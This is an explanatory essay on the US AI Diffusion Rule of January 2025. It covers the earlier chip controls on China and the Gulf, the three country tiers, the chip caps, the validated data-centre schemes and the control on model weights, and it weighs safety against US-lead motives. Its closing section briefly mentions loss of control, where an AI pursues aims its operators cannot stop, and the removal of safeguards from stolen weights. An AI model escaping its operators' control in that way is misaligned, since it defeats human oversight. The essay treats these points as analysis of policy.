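# The AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers: AI safety or US dominance?

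## From chip controls on China to a worldwide licence, 2022 to 2024

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation that required a government licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. Exceptions to the licence requirement in effect sorted countries into three groups: a few favoured countries that could buy almost freely, a large middle group that could buy up to a limit, and the countries under US arms embargo, which could buy almost nothing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally removed most of it only on 19 November 2026. Officials had defended the rule by citing both the dangers of very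 capable AI and the value of an American lead, and it is not obvious which of the two shaped it.

Neither account easily explains why Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, faced a limit on AI chips while neutral Ireland did not. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), named 18 favoured destinations besides the United States and gave two criteria for choosing them. The government had to have measures in place against diversion, the passing of technology to a country or user barred from receiving it. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the shared security and foreign policy interests of the US and its allies. A defence treaty was not a criterion, and only 12 of the 31 NATO members other than the US made the list. BIS did not publish findings for each country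 with the list, so Poland and Portugal had to guess which criterion they had failed.

The two criteria concern leakage and common purpose, not how dangerous an AI model would be in Polish hands. Distinguishing three claims that US officials often made together helps explain how an ally could fail such criteria.

The frontier-risk reason is that the most capable models could do grave harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or through an accident. If that is right, there is a case for slowing their spread even among friendly countries. The US-lead reason is that the United States should stay ahead in AI and that other countries should build on American technology, not Chinese. This reason would hold even if every model were harmless. Diversion happens when chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. A government that worries about diversion must already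 have some other reason to keep chips from the forbidden buyer. In October 2022 that reason was to keep them from a rival's armed forces, a long-standing purpose of export controls.

### Chips, weights and licences

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. A new model produces nonsense until its developers train it by feeding it huge quantities of data while an algorithm scores its outputs and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve them. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the rule that the weights are the valuable part, since a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can send it anywhere in an instant.

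Advanced AI chips are data-centre processors that carry out many simple multiplications at once, both to train a model and to run it for users afterwards. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them wired together in one cluster. US export law rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for this work in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The main threshold BIS set in 2023 was 4,800.

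Very few companies can supply such chips. In these years Nvidia designed most of them, with AMD a distant second, and both relied on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. TSMC depended on machines from a handful of toolmakers, several of them American, and on the Dutch firm ASML for the lithography equipment that prints the finest circuits. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years of accumulated know-how to run. A country that loses access to this supply chain therefore cannot quickly build another, which makes chips tempting to control.

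The US controls chip exports through licences. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, with technical thresholds for each entry and the destinations to which the control applies. A seller whose chip exceeds the threshold, and whose customer is in one of those destinations, must apply to BIS, which decides together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The applicant's chances depend largely on the review policy that BIS sets for the destination. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect to get the licence, and the requirement mainly lets the government see who is buying. Under a presumption of denial, the requirement is close to a ban. BIS can also write licence exceptions, which let a seller who meets certain conditions ship without applying. The controls still apply after a chip leaves the US, so a firm in Singapore that wants to resell one to a third country may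 also need a US licence.

Most advanced chips never pass through the United States. The US can still control them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers an item made abroad if it is the "direct product" of US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. DLA Piper's briefing *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) identified this rule as part of what made the 2022 controls so sweeping. Since practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools or design software, the rule can cover nearly any advanced AI chip in the world. However, it applies only to destinations that BIS names, and BIS kept adding destinations over the next two years.

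### October 2022: China

In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change of doctrine. The US had until then worked on a "sliding scale", under which it only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* that this was no longer enough for foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He justified the change solely by the need for a lead, and did not warn about dangerous AI models in the speech. He also cited the restrictions on Russia earlier that year as proof that export controls could be more than preventive, and could impose costs on an adversary and weaken its forces over time.

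Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but gave other reasons. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and decisions, to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens without regard for human rights. It also cited an intelligence assessment that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The rule required a licence for the chips, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also covered equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could not simply make the ones it could no longer buy.

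The controls applied to the whole country, so a Chinese hospital or games company needed a licence just as a weapons laboratory did. The real aim may have been Sullivan's, to hold back Chinese AI in general, but BIS gave a military explanation for controls this broad. It pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the deliberate removal of barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, which made it hard for a seller to tell where an item would end up. BIS had tried listing individual buyers, and the same rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on its blacklist, the Entity List. If BIS could not list buyers fast enough, the military reason alone would be enough to explain a country-wide control.

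The official account still touched on leadership in AI. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler noted that China sought to become a world leader in AI by 2030, then said that it was using these capabilities for surveillance and to "fuel its military modernization". She mentioned China's ambition but used only the military use to justify the controls.

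### October 2023: third countries and foreign subsidiaries

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions in China with slower connections. A year later, BIS had found that these versions were nearly as good for training AI models. It dropped the test of connection speed and added one of performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area), so that buyers could not get round the limit by buying a larger number of smaller chips.

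The geographical changes mattered more for what came later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) extended the licence requirement from China to dozens of other countries. BIS would presume denial for those under US arms embargo and approval for others, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), that were on older US lists drawn up over security or missile technology. The rule also required a licence anywhere in the world when the buyer had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS said in the accompanying press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), that this was meant to stop firms from those countries obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

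BIS required a licence for Saudi purchases to prevent diversion to China, not because of anything the Saudis might do with AI. It cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries abroad, and that some were operating data centres outside China with them. The second practice was harder to deal with, because a company that rents computing power over the internet imports nothing. BIS asked for public comments on how to regulate cloud providers but took no further action at the time.

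In two passages of the 2023 text, officials' stated concern began to shift from what a supercomputer can calculate to what a trained model can do. They described "frontier AI capabilities" as particularly problematic because large models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. The concern was still about China's use of the technology, since the text went straight on to China's goal of surpassing the military capability of the US and its allies. The passages did not mention models that harm people by accident or are used by terrorist groups.

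In the other passage, BIS recalled that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it its powers, says national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in technology. BIS said it had therefore tried not to undercut that leadership in 2022. Here, keeping the lead is a reason to limit the controls. American firms stay ahead partly by selling abroad and spending the proceeds on research, so a control that loses them too many customers could let competitors take the market. The goal of keeping the lead can therefore support either restricting or promoting exports, depending on the buyer, and in the Gulf it supported both.

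### The Gulf purchases, 2023 and 2024

The Gulf states wanted very large numbers of chips, had the money to pay for them, and had close commercial ties with China. Washington had begun to intervene before the October 2023 rule. Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries* reported on an August 2023 filing in which Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to seek licences for some A100 and H100 products bound for certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia gave no reason. According to the business news site AGBI, officials who imposed a similar requirement in 2022 had cited the risk of military use in China or diversion to it.

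The Emirati AI company G42 then became the test case. According to Fortune (2024), the *New York Times* reported in November 2023 on G42's links with Chinese companies, including Huawei, which is under US sanctions, and within weeks G42 announced that it was cutting off its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides", its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times*. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company. Tarun Chhabra, a senior White House adviser on technology, later said that the US had not objected because G42 had broken with Huawei (Bhat, 2024).

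The break with Huawei addressed the fear of diversion, since Chinese equipment or partners inside a data centre could give China access to the technology there. It also moved an important customer from a Chinese supplier to American ones, which served the aim of preserving the US lead by promoting American technology. It would have done little about frontier risk, because removing Huawei parts from a network does not make a dangerous model safer unless the only danger considered is that China will obtain it.

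Despite approval in one case, officials in May 2024 were slowing down licences for large shipments to the Middle East while they carried out a security review, according to Hawkins and King (2024), in *US Officials Rein In AI Chip Sales to Middle East*, a Bloomberg report. They wanted a comprehensive strategy for advanced chips overseas, including who would manage and guard the facilities that trained AI models. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East* attributed the delay to concerns about resale of the chips to China, remote use by Chinese firms to train language models, and military development. Officials had not yet defined a large shipment, according to unnamed people quoted in AJOT's *US Is Slowing AI Chip Exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD*. A company planning a data centre years ahead could do little more than guess whether it would get a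 licence, whereas a published allowance for each country would at least give it a number to plan around.

That December, the US government let Microsoft send advanced chips to a Microsoft-run site in the UAE, with extensive prohibitions, according to GZERO Media (2024), citing Axios. GZERO wrote that the administration wanted the wider G42 deal to shut out the Chinese government, which had been seeking influence over Gulf technology.

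### October 2024: trusted data centres and the memorandum

BIS had meanwhile turned the Gulf bargain into a procedure. Under the data-centre validated end user scheme, which took effect on 2 October 2024, an operator in a country that needed a licence could win approval once and then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Countries under arms embargo could not take part. According to BIS in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to disclose its current and potential customers, its business links with blacklisted organisations, its cybersecurity plans and its controls on who could enter the building or log in. It also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report twice a year. The agencies would also consider whether the applicant's government had given Washington assurances about safe and secure use.

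BIS had widened its reasons again. It repeated its points about military planning, electronic warfare and mass surveillance, and added that advanced models could "diffuse dangerous capabilities" by lowering the barrier to making cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A lower barrier helps anyone who wants such weapons, not only the army of a state that already has nuclear ones. This is recognisably the frontier-risk reason, and it appeared in a rule that mainly made exports easier. BIS also listed the benefits of AI for health care, education and food, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), which announced the scheme, presented the scheme as part of a strategy to ensure that the US "leads the way" in responsible AI.

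BIS could require an approved operator to promise not to provide computing power above a set threshold to entities or countries of concern, a condition that serves all three reasons. For someone who fears diversion, it addresses the remote use that had troubled BIS in 2023. For someone who fears frontier AI, it limits who can train a model capable of helping to build weapons. For an official who wants to preserve the American lead, it keeps Chinese developers short of computing power while the data centre fills up with American chips. All three could support the condition, and its wording would not show which reason lay behind it.

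On 24 October 2024 the White House combined the reasons in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), which told federal agencies how to develop, use and protect AI for national security. The memorandum strongly emphasises that to "retain its lead in AI", the country must keep developing the best chips and building the most advanced computing infrastructure. It also gives safety a substantial place, defining AI safety to include accidents and unintended behaviour as well as malicious use. It directs the government's AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, with developers taking part voluntarily, for risks such as cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy".

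The two are connected by the claim that American leadership allows like-minded parties to "collectively mitigate the risks of AI misuse and accidents". On this view the lead is a means to safety, because whoever is in front can set the standards and has time to be careful. The argument is serious, but it depends on the leader giving up some of its advantage to be careful, and a government determined to extend its lead has a reason not to. In a speech on the same day, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) denied that there was a conflict and argued that safety helps to maintain the lead. He said that early railways ran faster once they had safety standards, and that agencies would adopt AI systems sooner if they trusted them.

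The memorandum lists model weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that would make it much cheaper for someone else to recreate or use a powerful model, and says that the government must guard against losing them. This instruction appears in the part on foreign intelligence threats, which states that the purpose of protection is "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities". That part does not cite the danger a stolen model might pose as a reason for protecting it.

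In the speech, Sullivan previewed "a new global approach to AI diffusion". It would cover exports of the chips needed for frontier models, wide access to computing power short of the frontier, partnerships between American AI firms and foreign countries, and safety and security standards for those partnerships. He described a lead "that we want to extend" and wanted the US to become the technology partner of choice, ideally before other countries had committed so heavily to Chinese technology that switching would be expensive. He called the policy "protect and promote". A week earlier, Friedland (2024), in *Commerce Considering Country-Specific Chip Export Caps*, had relayed a Bloomberg report that officials were considering capping chip exports to particular countries. They were focusing on the Gulf, out of concern that chips bound for the Middle East were really going to China.

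When the rule appeared in January 2025, its ceilings applied far beyond the Gulf. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended US jurisdiction by replacing the lists of countries in the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips with the word "worldwide". It called the new controls a logical extension of the old ones, which had rested on the finding that even small quantities of chips were a risk in the hands of certain military and intelligence services. The new controls dealt with everyone else's access to quantities large enough to train the most advanced models. Concern about China's army was enough to justify the earlier controls, but it could justify a limit on Portugal only if chips or models were likely to leak from there. BIS needed a reason that applied to friendly countries for any restriction beyond that.

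## How the January 2025 rule sorted countries and rationed chips

The new licence requirement applied to every country, from Canada to Iran. BIS treated countries differently through exceptions to the requirement and through its policies for reviewing licence applications. The law firm King & Spalding's briefing *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) called the exceptions "off-ramps". Commentators called the resulting groups of countries tiers 1, 2 and 3.

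| | Members | Advanced AI chips | Closed weights of the largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and Canada; in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland; in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence and no ceiling for companies based in tier 1 | No licence for companies based in tier 1, if they store the weights securely |
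| Tier 2 | Every country not in the other two rows | Small orders without a licence; larger ones up to a country cap or through approved data centres | Presumption of denial, except for tier 1 companies with secure sites there |
| Tier 3 | Macau and the arms-embargoed countries: Afghanistan, Belarus, Cambodia, Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe, and a few that lawyers listed differently | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

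The last row is uncertain because BIS identified the embargoed countries by referring to Country Group D:5, a list elsewhere in the export regulations, instead of naming them in the rule. Lawyers who copied out the list got different results. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) includes Burma and Cyprus but not Nicaragua. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) includes Nicaragua but not Burma or Cyprus.

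Gibson Dunn pointed out that Tier 2 put Israel, Singapore, and members of NATO and the European Union together with countries that US officials often treat as likely places for evading export controls.

The rule left chip sales to the 18 favoured allies and partners almost unrestricted. The White House announced "no restrictions", but a buyer there had to sign a certificate once, promising not to pass the chips to a company based outside tier 1 or rent such a company enough computing power to train one of the largest models. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's chips totalled at least 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

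BIS left the existing chip controls in place for tier 3. Two other exceptions limited the rule's effect on ordinary trade outside tier 3. One covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and the other covered private companies developing, making or storing chips for permitted customers.

### How a tier 2 buyer could get chips

Under the exception for small orders, a tier 2 buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s, each calendar year without a licence. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy of the certification. The chips had to go directly to their final owner, not through a distributor. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

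Small orders did not count towards a country's cap, so the total it could import through them depended on how many separate buyers it had. Thirty universities ordering 1,700 H100s each would receive 51,000 in one year, more than the country's entire three-year cap. One company could not get the same result by ordering through thirty subsidiaries, because the regulation, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company.

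Anyone who wanted more had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the licences it had granted for a country reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and would then refuse further applications. This cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027 and was the same for every tier 2 country, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as Iceland, with about 400,000. Chips imported before 2025 did not count towards the cap, and chips stopped counting if they broke, disappeared or left the country.

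BIS counted licences against the cap as it granted them, so early applicants could use up the whole allowance. It made hoarding harder by requiring applicants to attach a purchase order for the actual quantity and by generally limiting licences to one year instead of the usual four. The cap also allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful. A country buying a model with twice the H100's TPP would reach its limit after 25,000 chips.

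A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The White House said these agreements would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts. The regulation had a place to list countries that had given such assurances, but BIS had listed none when it published the rule.

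A data-centre company could apply to become a national validated end user, and if approved, its chips did not count towards the country cap. BIS created this status by splitting its October 2024 scheme for data centres into a national and a universal version. Companies based anywhere outside tier 3 could apply for the national version, and each approval covered one company in one country. The company's ceiling started at 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 and rose to 1.58 billion (100,000) by the end of that year, 4.27 billion (270,000) by the end of 2026 and 5.06 billion (320,000) in 2027. Several companies could hold approvals in the same country, each with its own ceiling.

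The conditions for approval took up more than two pages of the Federal Register. The area around the servers could have no windows. The site needed a round-the-clock guard patrol, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Many conditions were aimed at China and the other tier 3 countries. The operator could have no ties to their armed forces, and had to end any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based there. It also had to report its chips and customers twice a year, and show that it could verify the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal took to travel between the chips and a secure server nearby, since a long delay could mean that the chips were somewhere else.

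A company with good security might still not get national approval. One of the guidelines reproduced by AGORA made approval depend on an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, although another passage said only that US officials might seek assurances first. The guidelines also barred every validated operator, however many chips it had, from training one of the largest models outside tier 1 without permission from BIS.

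The universal version was open only to companies based in tier 1. A single approval let a company build data centres in any tier 1 or tier 2 country, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. It had no fixed ceiling. BIS instead limited how a company could distribute its total advanced computing power, including that of its parents and subsidiaries:

- It could put no more than 25% outside tier 1.
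- It could put no more than 7% in any single tier 2 country.
- A company based in the United States could put no more than 50% outside the United States.

An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have put 250,000 in tier 2 countries, but at most 70,000 in any one of them. It would have needed at least four countries to use its full share. The White House thought the 7% allowance was likely to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, but a company would have needed about 2.9 million in total to put even 200,000 in one country.

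Because the limits were shares, a company that had reached them could expand abroad only if it also expanded at home. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export regulations for telling companies where their computing power must be. The 50% limit is the hardest of the three to explain as a precaution against diversion, because an American company could not keep 60% of its chips in Canada, while a Canadian company with identical security could keep all of its chips there. The 50% limit fits better with the White House's stated aim for the universal scheme, which was to strengthen American and allied leadership "while keeping frontier training at home".

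### Why headquarters mattered

The conditions on a sale depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters. If only the destination had counted, a Chinese company could have set up a subsidiary in Germany and bought unlimited chips.

The October 2023 rule had already applied a headquarters test to companies with parents in Macau or an embargoed country, and BIS now extended it to tier 2. An Emirati-owned data centre in Frankfurt could not use the tier 1 exception, though its owner could apply for a licence or for national validated status. The test applied to the owner of the chips, whoever owned the building. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed validation.

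The same test helped American companies in tier 2 countries. In Poland, a local cloud company without validated status would have had to share 50,000 H100s with every other Polish applicant over three years. An American competitor with universal status and a million H100s worldwide could have installed 70,000 there by itself. The Polish company could have caught up only by obtaining national validated status and meeting all its conditions.

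The American company might not have needed universal status to avoid the Polish cap. Licence applications from tier 1 companies had a presumption of approval, and the Bureau of Industry and Security described the cap as applying to users based outside tier 1. On that reading, an American company's licences would not have counted against Poland's allowance. But the rule was poorly drafted, and its clause on caps also covered exports "to or within" a tier 2 country, apparently whoever the buyer was.

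A company's headquarters also mattered when it rented chips. BIS told American cloud providers to be suspicious if the US subsidiary of a company based outside tier 1 wanted to train one of the largest models on their machines. The chips would stay in the United States, but the customer would receive the finished weights and might send them to its parent. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If it did, the provider was supposed to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one.

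### The control on model weights

BIS also placed a new control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It used computation as a rough measure of capability because, for a given design, models trained with more computation generally perform better. Perkins Coie put the threshold at about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the control did not affect any existing model.

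The Bureau of Industry and Security used a very simple network to show how to count operations. For each piece of training data, the network needs two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to work out how the weights should change. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* pieces of data therefore takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations. By this formula, a model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion pieces of data would need 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold.

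Operations used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, also counted. If more than 10% of the operations involved unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Without this provision, a developer could have trained a very large model, used its output to train a smaller one, and exported the smaller one without a licence.

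Companies based in tier 1 could receive controlled weights without a licence in any tier 1 or tier 2 country if the storage site met cybersecurity and staff-vetting standards. Licence applications for companies based elsewhere faced a presumption of denial. An American developer could store its model on an American company's secure servers in India, but could not expect a licence to give the weights to an Indian company.

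BIS also claimed authority over foreign models if they were trained on chips covered by US export law. Since the law covered nearly all advanced chips, few large closed models would have fallen outside this claim. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce it abroad and wondered how foreign developers would find out about it.

The threshold could rise as published models improved, but nothing in the formula would lower it. A closed model was exempt if its training had taken fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on a set of widely used benchmarks. If matching that open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt, on the reasoning that nobody would steal a model when they could download a better one. Better algorithms usually reduce the computation needed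 for a given level of performance, but BIS specified that they would not lower the exemption.

A developer who published a model's weights needed no licence, however large the model. BIS judged that for the time being the benefits of open models, for example to independent safety researchers and small companies, outweighed the risks. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could also retrain an open model and keep the result closed. The control did not apply unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the figure used for the exemption, whichever was higher. (BIS gave the first number as 2 × 10²⁵ in its explanation, but the text of the control has 2.5.)

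BIS put no new restrictions on access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A hospital in Brazil could use the most capable American model this way without a licence. Validated operators could also rent chips to customers who wanted to run models but not train them. The difference between using a model and holding its weights matters for safety because developers build in safeguards against dangerous requests, and BIS noted that someone who has the weights can more easily remove those safeguards.

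### What the allowances could train

Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how far the chip limits would have prevented frontier training. If an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of this, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, each chip contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, 50,000 chips would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in five million seconds, or about 58 days.

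| Allowance | Equivalent in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one year | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Country cap | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Country cap, doubled | 100,000 | 29 days |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 40,000 | 72 days |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 320,000 | 9 days |

Different assumptions would change these figures, but not enough to change the general result. At 30% utilisation, the 50,000 chips would need 77 days instead of 58. If the developer could do all the training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast, the chips would need about 29 days.

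Small orders alone would not have given a buyer enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that runs longer than about nine months are probably not economically worthwhile. In nine months, the 1,700 H100s a buyer could get through small orders in a year would complete about a sixth of those operations, and three years' worth, 5,100 chips, would complete about half.

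The country cap was a much weaker barrier. About 10,600 H100s, little more than a fifth of the cap, could reach 10²⁶ operations in nine months. Getting that many chips into one cluster for one developer would have been difficult, because banks, hospitals and government departments would have drawn on the same allowance. But a government that wanted a large model badly enough could have given it priority.

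National validated operators would have had plenty of chips, but the rule banned them from training the largest models outside tier 1. BIS could enforce the ban through reports, inspections and the threat of withdrawing approval.

The threshold was fixed, but leading developers were moving past it. The Bureau of Industry and Security had set the ceilings for national operators about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced training would need. Its schedule implies that it expected such training to need about 120,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. The standard country cap would have stayed at 50,000 until the end of 2027.

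Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A tier 2 country that put its entire cap into one cluster would have needed about nine and a half months to match that run, and nearly four years to complete one five times as large.

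The cap would therefore have done little to stop a determined country from training a model at the 10²⁶ level, and BIS expected such models to make activities that threatened US security significantly easier. It would have done much more to keep that country behind the leading developers, and the gap would have grown each year the cap stayed the same.

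## The reasons the US government gave for the rule

BIS began the rule's preamble, the dozen or so pages of explanation before the legal text, with the harm that people could do with advanced AI. It mentioned American leadership mainly as a reason not to restrict exports too much. The White House put leadership first when it announced the rule. The rule's limit looks more like a way to preserve a lead than a way to prevent harm, because it keeps countries behind the leading developers without stopping them from training a dangerous model.

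### The argument in the preamble

The Bureau of Industry and Security took its list of dangers from a February 2024 threat assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The dangers were that better models could have military and intelligence uses, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and assist in human rights violations such as mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar view on weapons in April 2024 and applied it to both governments and non-state groups.

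In one example from BIS, a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give a novice a protocol for making a weapon and troubleshooting help that would otherwise require an expert. This is the clearest case of the frontier-risk reason, because the danger does not depend on where the novice lives or which country is ahead in AI. By contrast, the United States objected to the military uses on the list only when certain actors pursued them, since it was adopting AI for its own armed forces.

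BIS then connected these dangers to exports. It wrote that sending advanced models, or the means to produce them, anywhere outside the United States increased the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. This makes some sense, since a second site gives thieves another target even if it is as secure as the first. Without this premise, BIS could have justified controls on China but not on Portugal.

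BIS usually wrote of "diversion or misuse", which could include harm by the buyer itself. But it never explained how a company in a friendly country would misuse a model. Its concrete examples were of technology reaching someone else, such as a Chinese company buying chips through a foreign subsidiary or a terrorist group getting a model's weights.

BIS also gave reasons for allowing some exports. It argued that the world would miss much of the benefit of AI unless vetted foreign organisations could get large numbers of chips, or the models themselves. These organisations might find uses that American firms would not. BIS mentioned drug development, climate modelling and personal tutors, and noted that the Export Control Reform Act required it to concentrate on technologies that could pose a serious threat.

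The other reason was that national security required the United States to stay ahead in AI. BIS concluded that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad, and store their models there, to serve foreign customers well, so the controls had to leave room for this. BIS also cited US leadership in AI when it gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

In the government's formal argument, the dangers justify a worldwide licence requirement, and the benefits and the American lead justify the exceptions. This is a coherent case for controlling exports with some care, but it does not establish how many chips to allow. BIS derived the ceilings on national validated operators from its forecast of frontier clusters, but it gave no comparable derivation for the country cap, saying only that the cap would limit diversion and encourage companies to seek validated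 status.

### Buying time for safety work

BIS also claimed that "staged" diffusion would allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models more fully, and for "the development of safety mitigations", before the best weights and largest clusters spread around the world. Suppose an American developer trained a model in early 2025 and tests showed it could help someone make a pathogen. Developers would have about a year to improve their safeguards before a company in a tier 2 country had enough chips to train an equivalent. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could use that time to start checking orders more carefully.

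This is the best frontier-risk argument in the preamble, because it applies to honest buyers too. A careful company in Warsaw could release a dangerous model because nobody yet knew what such models could do. The argument also explains why BIS might want to keep tier 2 a fixed distance behind the leaders, which otherwise looks like a concern about who is ahead. That distance protects everyone else if the leaders use their head start to make each generation of models safer.

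The rule had no mechanism to make this happen. The ceilings for national operators rose on a timetable, to eight times their initial level by 2027, regardless of what anyone learned about the models. BIS said it had not set ceilings for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the industry were changing. It promised annual reviews for those years but did not mention the results of safety tests. The exemption for weaker closed models would expand when someone published a better open model, even if nobody had found a way to make models that capable safe. BIS could have amended the rule after an alarming discovery, but it set no procedure for doing so.

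The time available for safety work also depended on China. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) said that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and that "every minute counts". If that was right, Chinese developers could reach a new level of capability at around the same time as national operators in tier 2, and would not wait for American safety work. A longer lead over China would then allow more time for safety, much as the October 2024 memorandum had argued, but BIS did not require anyone to spend that time on safety work.

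### Accidents and loss of control

Nearly all the harms described in the preamble are intentional. The exception is a warning, quoted from the October memorandum, that harmful outcomes could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. BIS introduced the quotation with the word "importantly", but neither its argument nor any provision of the rule relied on the warning. On the next page, BIS listed three ways the spread of AI would affect national security: theft and diversion, the benefits of wide access, and American leadership. The list did not include accidents.

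The preamble does not discuss loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its operators did not choose and they cannot stop it. BIS mentioned AI agents, which can take actions by themselves, but only as tools that could help laypeople write code or use scientific instruments, or help malicious actors carry out cyberattacks. The term "safety mitigations" might be broad enough to include protection against accidents, but the safeguards BIS described elsewhere were the kind that stop a chatbot from helping a user build weapons.

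The government's AI Safety Institute had only a small role in the rule. It would work with the Department of Energy to judge how capable the best open model was, so that exporters could tell whether a closed model was exempt. BIS did not make any export depend on the results of the institute's safety tests.

The Export Control Reform Act may partly explain the omission. It deals with military potential and threats to national security, and an accident at a foreign company's data centre does not fit easily under either. A serious enough accident would still threaten national security, so BIS could have made that argument.

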